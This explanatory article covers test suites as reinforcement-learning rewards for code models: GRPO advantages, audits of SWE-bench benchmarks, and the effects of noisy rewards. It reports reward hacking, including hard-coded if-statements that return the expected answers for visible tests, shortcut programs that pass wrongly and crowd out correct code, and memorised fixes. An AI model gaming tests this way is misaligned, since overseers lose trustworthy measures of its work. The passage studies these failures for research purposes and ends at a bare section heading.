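# Test suites as reward signals for code generation

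## How does a test suite become a reward?

Language models write code as they write other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a fluent program can still be wrong. Because programs can be run, developers judge generated code mostly by executing it on inputs for which they know the right result. They now also use those results to train models through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, receives a number for it (the reward), and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that earned higher rewards. When the reward comes from tests, the people who write the tests also determine, often unintentionally, which programs the model learns to write.

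### Tests, oracles and suites

A test runs a program on an input and uses an oracle to compare the program's behavior with the expected behavior. For example, a function might return the median of a list, which is the middle value once the list is in order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even number of items. One test might run the function on [3, 1, 2], with an oracle that only checks whether the returned value equals 2.

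A test suite is a set of such checks. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a set of pairs, each with an input $I_i$ and an expected output $O_i$. As *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out, the expected output depends only on the problem and the input, not on how a program arrives at it. One suite can therefore test any number of previously unseen programs, so it can serve as an automatic reward.

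The simplest oracle checks whether the output equals a stored answer, but this can reject correct programs when a problem has several right answers, such as printing any shortest route through a maze. *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of competition problems, includes custom checkers for such cases, which are small programs that decide whether an output satisfies the problem statement. Many oracles also enforce limits on time and memory. A typical problem on Codeforces, a programming contest site, allows two seconds and 256 megabytes, so a program that gives the right answer after a minute fails.

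### Three uses of a suite

Training converts test results into a reward and uses it to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A finished model working as an agent writes, runs and revises code, using test results as feedback. When a test fails, it reads the failure, edits the program and tries again, but its weights don't change. Benchmarks use test results only to score and rank finished systems.

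Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used tests in all three ways. During training, they ran the model's programs on each problem's tests and turned the results into a reward. On a new problem, the system could run the trained model's drafts on the example tests printed in the problem statement, which are called visible tests. If some drafts passed, the system kept a promising opening section of one and had the model rewrite the rest. If all failed, a second model tried to repair a failed draft, using the error type as a guide. A separate set of hidden tests, called held-out tests, was used only to determine the benchmark score. Le and colleagues warn that a program can pass the visible tests and still fail the held-out ones.

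The uses differ in how much information the model gets from the tests. A training reward is usually one number per program, while an agent may see the failing input and the full error message. Visible tests also let a model pass without solving the problem. In MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the prompt contains the three tests that decide the score, and Le and colleagues note that a model may occasionally write an if-statement that returns the expected answers for just those inputs. When this happens in training, it is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

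### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is now the most common version of reinforcement learning for tasks with an automatic checker. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, using a learned model to score the answers. For code, the score comes from running the tests instead.

A step begins with one task, for which the model writes a group of $G$ programs, often 8 or 16. The trainer runs each program on the suite and gives it a reward. Xu and colleagues give the standard choice, the all-pass reward, for a program $C$ and a suite of $m$ tests:

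$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_i) = O_i \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{Exec}(C, I_i)$ is the output of the program on input $I_i$. A program that fails one test out of a hundred gets the same zero reward as one that fails all hundred. The main alternative, the pass-share reward, is based on the share of tests passed. Xu and colleagues' formula assumes an ideal test suite, but in practice the trainer uses whatever suite is available.

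Next the trainer compares each program with its group. The advantage of program $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The optimizer then makes every token of an above-average program more likely and every token of a below-average program less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. Every token in a program gets the same advantage, so if nine lines are correct and the tenth is wrong, all ten become less likely. The optimizer can separate the good lines from the bad one only by comparing many samples.

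Suppose the task is the median function and the model writes four programs. The first is correct. The other three sort the list and return the item in the middle position, which is wrong for lists of even length. What the model learns from these four depends entirely on the suite:

| Suite | Rewards | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] → 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| the same, plus [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
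| the same, but with 2.5 mistyped as 25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. The standard deviation is also zero, and trainers set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by zero. Only the middle row changes the model, making it more likely to write the correct program.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the move. If $k$ of $G$ programs pass, the update is the difference between the average direction that favours the passing programs and the average direction that favours the failing ones, multiplied by

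$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For four programs, this factor is 0.43 when one or three pass, 0.5 when two pass, and 0 when none or all pass. If each program passes with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ programs in a group pass or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, a task that the model solves half the time produces such a useless group less than 1% of the time, but a task that it solves 5% of the time produces one about two-thirds of the time.

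This is algebra about rewards of 0 and 1, so it holds for code as well as for mathematics. The figures here on how often unanimous groups occur, however, come from mathematics. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight, using a dataset of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and samples more tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. Accuracy on a maths competition rose from 42% to 50% when this step was added to a run that already had DAPO's other improvements. This was a single sequence of additions, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that unanimous groups make training less effective.

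Discarding these tasks doesn't fix a poor test suite. In the first row of the table, the trainer would treat the median task as mastered and drop it, even though three of its four programs are wrong.

### Wrong verdicts

Those three programs are false positives, wrong programs that pass the suite. The last row of the table contains a false negative, a correct program that fails the suite. Training on either kind of error can teach a model the wrong behavior.

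False positives come from missing or overly easy tests, while false negatives come mostly from defects in the tests themselves, of which typing errors are the simplest. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many samples per problem, traces false negatives in one widely used dataset to two causes. Some tests accept only one output when the problem allows several. Others use inputs that break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the problem statement guarantees a positive number. Correct programs may behave differently on these invalid inputs because the problem doesn't define what should happen.

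A suite's tests must agree with a correct reference solution and expose wrong programs that look plausible. Xu and colleagues call these requirements soundness and discrimination. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, and when they train models to write tests, they observe that rewarding only soundness encourages trivial ones.

### What coverage measures

Programmers have long used coverage to judge whether a suite is thorough, but the word has more than one meaning. Here is the faulty median function in Python:

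```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The single test [3, 1, 2] → 2 passes and executes every line, so line coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests run) is 100%. But the function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], when the correct answer is 2.5.

Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage because it measures how many of the possible directions at each decision the tests exercise. If a function flips the sign of a negative number and then returns it, testing only −3 runs every line but never the case where the condition is false, so line coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%. Branch coverage doesn't expose the bug in the faulty median function, which contains no decisions, because the code for lists of even length is missing and coverage tools measure only code that exists.

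A correct version does contain the decision:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

On this version, the same test runs four of the five lines in the body and one of the two branches, so measuring coverage reveals the gap. Code coverage therefore depends on which program is measured. This matters a good deal in training, because the suite stays fixed while the model writes new programs at every step. High coverage on a reference solution is limited evidence that the suite is thorough, but a program under test may score high only because it lacks much of the code it needs.

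Coverage of required behaviour instead measures how much of what the task requires is tested. The median has two cases, odd and even length, and the test covers one of them. No tool can work out this figure from the code, so somebody has to list the requirements. People can disagree about what belongs there. For example, the definition above doesn't specify what the function should do with an empty list.

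To compute a mutation score, a tool plants small bugs in a working program, one at a time, and measures the share that the tests catch. For example, it can plant four bugs in the correct median function: leave out the sorting, reverse the odd-or-even condition, use `s[m]` twice in the last line, or divide by 3 in that line. The test on [3, 1, 2] catches only the first two, for a score of 50%. Adding [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 catches the other two. Of the measures a tool can compute, the mutation score is closest to what a reward needs, because it counts the wrong programs that the suite rejects rather than the lines that it runs. Its weakness is that planted bugs are small edits, while a model may misread the task entirely.

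Coverage can also serve as a reward itself, but mostly for tasks other than generating code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, associates it with fuzzing (running a program on many unusual inputs to make it fail) and with locating bugs. For models that write programs from a description, the survey recommends using the outcome of running the code as the reward.

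### The first systems and what followed

Le and colleagues graded each program in *CodeRL* at −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1 if it passed them all. They compared it with one baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the likeliest next token. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had the model write new programs throughout training and added a reward that rose with the share of tests passed. On APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, their 770-million-parameter model solved 1.45% on the first attempt, against 1.30% without reinforcement learning. Letting it revise programs against example tests, as *CodeRL* had done, raised the figure to 3.27%, a much larger gain than the training reward gave, though this also meant drawing more programs per problem. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi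 and colleagues (2022) described a DeepMind system that learned from correct and incorrect human contest entries and used example tests to discard about 99% of its own samples. They also checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 APPS problems and found that 60% were wrong. Those problems had about 21 tests each. Wang and colleagues count an average of only 5.16 tests per problem in the APPS training set, from which *CodeRL* and *RLTF* drew their rewards, so those rewards may well have been even less reliable.

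Larger models and simpler training have replaced all three systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor built on the company's Gemini models that solved 1.7 times as many problems as the original. According to Masud and colleagues, GRPO-style updates have reduced the need for the separate scoring network that *CodeRL* relied on. The tasks have also grown. Systems such as SWE-Gym and DeepSWE train on whole software projects, where the model has to find a reported fault, edit the right files and pass the project's tests. Each run of a project's test suite takes far more computation than a run for a contest problem.

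## How often do the suites in use give the wrong verdict?

Li and colleagues found that even programming contest tests, which organisers write to judge strangers' programs, can accept many wrong programs. The best-known benchmarks for whole software projects instead use tests that developers wrote to confirm one change to their own code and that benchmark builders collected afterwards.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for later benchmarks. Each of its 2,294 tasks pairs an issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it, a code change the project's maintainers had already merged. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass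 with the original fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch patches that break something else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

Auditors have mostly studied two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks), and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. All three are benchmarks for ranking finished systems.

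### Tests written for one fix

A developer who fixes a bug knows what her own code does, so she has little reason to test for mistakes she didn't make or to allow for solutions she didn't choose. These omissions matter mainly when someone uses her tests to judge other people's patches.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false positive from seaborn, a plotting library. To resolve the issue, a patch had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The project's own test sets the same rows to missing in both. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from x and y separately, which works when the same rows are missing in each. If only x has a missing value, the two lists end up with different lengths and the patch raises an error. The reference patch (the fix that the maintainers merged) drops a row whenever either value is missing.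 The original test has full line coverage of that fix, but it checks only one of the cases that the issue describes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false negative in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that reads the hints correctly but has no function called `get_annotation` fails with an import error before any test in the file runs.

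Tests can also check more than the task description asks for. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in a single function. The benchmark's task description covers only the last issue, but the tests check all three. OpenAI reports that models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

### Wrong patches that pass

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new tests to find wrong patches that the original suites had accepted. The model first reads the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files, and picks three files where new tests might belong. It then uses outlines of those files to pick particular functions or classes, and then picks particular lines. It reads the code around those lines and writes the tests, along with any imports they need. Yu and colleagues sampled about 60 outputs per task, at an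 average cost of $1.60.

New tests also need an oracle. Yu and colleagues used the reference patch, running each new test on the project with that patch and again with the agent's patch. They marked a task as suspicious if the results differed, but a difference doesn't prove the agent wrong, because a generated test may check something that the issue leaves open. So two of the researchers read the tests and patches in each suspicious case and decided whether the original suite was inadequate.

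They also found errors in how SWE-bench reads test results from logs. Its parser missed some tests and mistook lines of description for the names of others. More than half of the tasks in both subsets had such errors in their lists of required tests, though most of the errors did not change a verdict.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
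| Agents' patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The rankings changed more than the scores did, because the entries' scores were close together. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, they tied for first at 53.6%. Yu and colleagues used the December 2024 leaderboards and left out entries whose makers hadn't published their patches.

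The 28.4% and 15.7% come only from tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are not general false-positive rates. The counts of tasks with weak tests are probably too low, because the method can't examine a task that no agent has passed and finds only the gaps that GPT-4o's tests happened to expose.

Other work on Verified points to higher figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong but got through because of a flaw in the benchmark's checking procedure. The paper doesn't treat this as a rate for all systems.

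A later project, SWE-ABS, generated plausible but wrong patches and then wrote tests that reject them. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that these tests reject about 20% of the patches that the original suites had accepted from the top 30 Verified submissions, and that all 30 submissions change rank. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because the added tests could unfairly reject unusual solutions.

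### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes its 500 tasks as a human-validated subset of SWE-bench. To select them, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, three to a task. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), they flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, but the screening measured only rejections of correct code. This helps explain why Yu and colleagues still found weak suites among the remaining tasks.

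Unfair tests also survived. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of all 138, 35.5% had tests that enforce one implementation, 18.8% had tests of functions that the description never mentions, and 5.1% had other problems.

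The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI examined. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not examine probably have few tests that reject most correct patches, since o3 passed them reliably, but they could easily have tests that are too lenient.

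A model can still pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. On such tasks, the benchmark partly measures whether the model saw the answer during training.

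Aggarwal and Hu looked for unfair tests in all 500 Verified tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only when both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though most of the 206 were clear cases. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

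A low pass rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by rerunning patches. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself then passed. However, loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

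The 61% therefore includes some wrong patches, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gain, a median of 45 tasks per submission, as an upper bound. One of the judges was the model that had loosened the tests, so the two checks aren't independent.

Taken at face value, the corrections from SWE-ABS and from Aggarwal and Hu would move scores in opposite directions. An average top-30 submission solves about 373 of the 500 tasks. Rejecting a fifth of those patches would remove about 75, and loosening the unfair tests would add at most about 45. This estimate is rough because the two projects may not have used the same 30 submissions. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in a total score, but each affected task still has the wrong verdict.

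### The replacement benchmark

After its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and descriptions that list requirements and interfaces. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a professional software engineer reviewed every problem and removed ambiguous tests. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

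OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, an automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own code environment and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

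- overly strict tests, which enforce details of implementation that the description doesn't specify;
- underspecified descriptions, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer couldn't reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested behaviour, so that incomplete fixes pass;
- misleading descriptions, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

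In one task from OpenLibrary, a book catalogue, the description gives examples of a table-of-contents entry with one space before a dividing bar, but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly fails.

Models can pass broken tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but the best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, a lucky choice of details or memory. With the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

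Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither gives a rate for the rest. The reviewers differed most over lenient tests. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

An independent audit criticised Pro before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and found many lenient suites. In a task from NodeBB, a forum program, users should be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supply one. The post also found a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose tests require the wrong answer. The developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark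 copied their tests from before they fixed this.

Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark, also audited Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. OpenAI's figure is a share of tasks, so the two can't be compared directly.

Aggarwal and Hu describe a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. The repairs may be incomplete. Aggarwal and Hu's own judges flagged 258 of the 731 original tasks (35%), and the rate was still 31% without those 75. But they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the judges flag sound tasks by mistake.

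### Passing tests and getting merged

Maintainers expect a patch to work, but they also expect readable code, documentation and new tests. A suite that runs the program can't check most of these additional requirements. When a maintainer rejects a passing patch for its style, the suite's verdict isn't a false positive, because the suite tests only whether the patch works.

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with manual review in its *Research Update*. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged none ready to merge.

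Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality, which makes it a false positive. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other code quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. Four patches are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but they show how much of the gap between passing the tests and being mergeable can come from things the tests didn't measure.

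In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know which patches were human and accepted only 68% of the human ones, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

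The maintainers' main reason for rejecting some patches was that they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while they rejected others only for poor code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections were for functional errors, so code quality doesn't account for the whole gap. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more passing patches that failed on core functionality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

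The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their code after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would never merge a patch that fails the tests. In a small check of 31 failing patches for 27 issues, maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, but the two studies used different samples and standards. Aggarwal and Hu selected tasks with suspect tests, while METR's patches came from a pilot and a follow-up check on three projects. A maintainer may also reject a patch for poor style even if it passes loosened tests.

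### Why the auditors disagree

Estimates of the share of flawed tasks in Verified alone range widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put it between 5% and 10%, partly because the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes maintainers had merged. A merge is evidence that the reference patch works, but it is little evidence of whether the tests would accept a different correct patch or reject a wrong one. OpenAI's February audit implies that at least 16% of tasks are flawed, and Aggarwal and Hu flag 23% for overly strict tests alone.

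Part of the difference comes from where auditors start. OpenAI began with tasks that a model had failed, which favours finding tests that are too strict. *Veritas* (2026) ran flawed answers against the official checkers of six agent benchmarks and found faults in both directions, but mostly leniency. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line, the checkers for 6 of the 66 audited tasks accepted a corrupted output that reviewers confirmed was defective. Leniency is also easier to prove, because it takes only one wrong patch that passes. To prove that a test is too strict, someone must first decide that a rejected patch is correct, often from a loosely worded issue.

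OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the tests, because its own models compete on both benchmarks it audited and flawed tests make their failures look less serious. Aggarwal and Hu's 35% figure for Pro gives OpenAI's conclusion some outside support, although they count only overspecified tests and took many of their validation labels from OpenAI's 2024 screening.

None of these rates can be applied to a training set, which has its own tasks and filtering. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited one such set, SWE-Gym, whose tasks also come from real projects. The audit used two families of language models to judge the tests and patches, and it released 1,087 tasks, 184 of them with repaired descriptions. Two authors then rechecked 15 patches that the audit had labelled false positives, without seeing the labels. One judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12,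 so the audit may have labelled some correct patches as wrong.

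## What do wrong verdicts teach a model?

Wrong verdicts during training change the model itself, rather than just distorting its score as they would in a benchmark. The harm depends more on which programs the suite misjudges than on how often it is wrong.

### The gap between two pass rates

Suppose that correct programs pass a suite with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong programs pass with probability FPR (the false positive rate). A perfect suite has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. False negatives lower the TPR, and false positives raise the FPR. If a share $c$ of the model's programs is correct, and a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is

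$$q = c\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

In a large GRPO group, before the division by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are therefore

$$\text{correct: } \mathrm{TPR} - q = (1-c)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) \qquad \text{wrong: } \mathrm{FPR} - q = -c\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

On average, a correct program gets TPR − FPR more reward than a wrong one. Suppose a suite passes 90% of correct programs (TPR) and 40% of wrong ones (FPR), and the model is right 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so a correct program has an expected advantage of +0.35 and a wrong one −0.15. The gap is 0.5, half of what a perfect suite would give.

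*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of training on Youden's index, $J$, which is the probability that a test suite passes a correct program minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. The theory predicts that wrong programs become rarer until they vanish if $J$ is positive, and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without improving. Errors that leave $J$ above zero slow training without changing where it ends, so training with a suite whose $J$ is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. When Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards at random, its accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$, as they had predicted.

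The theory also predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of training. Without them, the share of wrong programs eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ in the number of steps $t$, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as $1/t$. Late in training, nearly every program is correct. If all the correct ones pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on a rare wrong program. Random rejections of correct programs keep the standard deviation large, so that penalty stays small.

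### Why one average misleads

An average FPR describes a suite well only if every wrong program has the same chance of passing. A suite runs the same tests each time, so a wrong program normally gets the same verdict on every run. An FPR of 7% could mean that each wrong program passes 7% of the time, or that 7% of wrong programs always pass and the rest never do.

The following illustrative calculation, which doesn't come from any study, shows how different these are. At the start, 30% of a model's programs are correct, 5% use a shortcut that is wrong but always passes, and 65% are wrong in other ways and always fail. Each training step multiplies the share of each class by $e$ to the power of its expected reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. (Subtracting the group's average reward first would make no difference, because it would multiply every class by the same factor.)

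| Step | Reward, if correct programs always pass | Share correct | Reward, if correct programs pass 90% of the time | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 30% | 32% | 30% |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 86% | 93% | 69% |
| 18 | almost 100% | 86% | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 86% | 98% | 23% |

If correct programs always pass, they earn the same reward as the shortcut, so both grow at the same rate and their ratio stays at six to one. The reward approaches 100%, while the share of correct programs approaches 30/35, or 85.7%. If the same initial FPR of 7.1% had been spread evenly over all wrong programs, 98% of programs would have been correct after five steps, and the share would have kept rising towards 100%.

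Suppose a few unfair tests reject correct programs 10% of the time, so that the shortcut earns slightly more than a correct program. The ratio of correct programs to shortcuts starts at six to one and falls by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ at each step, so shortcuts become more common after $10 \ln 6$, or about 18, steps. From about step 5, the reward rises while correctness falls, so someone watching only the reward would think the run was healthy.

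The starting value of $J$, 0.93 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, does not predict this. $J$ changes because the FPR is an average over the wrong programs that the model currently writes. As the model stops writing the kinds that fail the tests, the shortcut makes up nearly all the remaining wrong programs and the FPR approaches 100%.

Rad and colleagues derive this multiplicative update for a version of GRPO that penalises large changes to the model. In their equations for plain GRPO, classes with equal rewards don't keep their proportions, and the class that is most common at the start eventually takes over. A single correct approach starting at 30% would therefore eliminate a shortcut starting at 5%. But if that 30% were split evenly among ten correct approaches, the shortcut would be the most common kind of passing program, and the equations imply that it would take over.

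### How much random error training tolerates

Most experiments on noisy rewards start from a reliable checker and flip some of its verdicts at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this for code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, and based the reward on the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to flip all the test results for the whole group of programs. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems without flipping any results.

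At flip rates up to 20%, the average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% that clean training reached. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The experiments were small, and at a flip rate of 20% the 95% interval for the difference from clean training runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

This tolerance is unsurprising. Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so at 20% the updates still point the right way on average, with 60% of their strength. Flipping the verdicts on individual programs does more damage because it scrambles the comparison within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 89.1% when whole groups flipped, 86.4% when single programs flipped and 85.4% when single test results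 flipped, against 90.0% with no noise. Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice, but the pattern suggests that their headline result concerns a mild form of noise. They also say that random flips, redrawn each time, don't model the persistent blind spots of a real checker.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects similar results from mathematics. In one study, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model's score on a set of 500 maths problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that noise lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes over the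 data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without the usual limit on step size. Under such conditions, a model slowed by noise may never catch up.

Tolerance results also call for caution because a model that improves under heavy noise hasn't necessarily learned from the reward. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve on familiar maths benchmarks even when the reward carries no information. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Some researchers think the optimizer amplified behaviours the model already had, while others suspect that the model had been trained on the benchmark.

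Wrong rewards do more damage when they match mistakes that the model already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used the model's own wrong answers as noise, storing them as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the answers they had collected as wrong were correct. Experimenters who don't check for this will overestimate how much noise a model has withstood.

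Several groups have tried to correct the reward instead of the checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats false positives and false negatives as separate noise rates and proposes two ways to correct the update for them. One needs only the false-negative rate, which is estimated during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. Both corrections helped in the paper's maths experiments, but they assume one error rate for all correct answers and another for all wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data even when given the true error rates. It would have the same problem in the three-class example, because a single error rate for wrong answers can't describe a shortcut that always passes.

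### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

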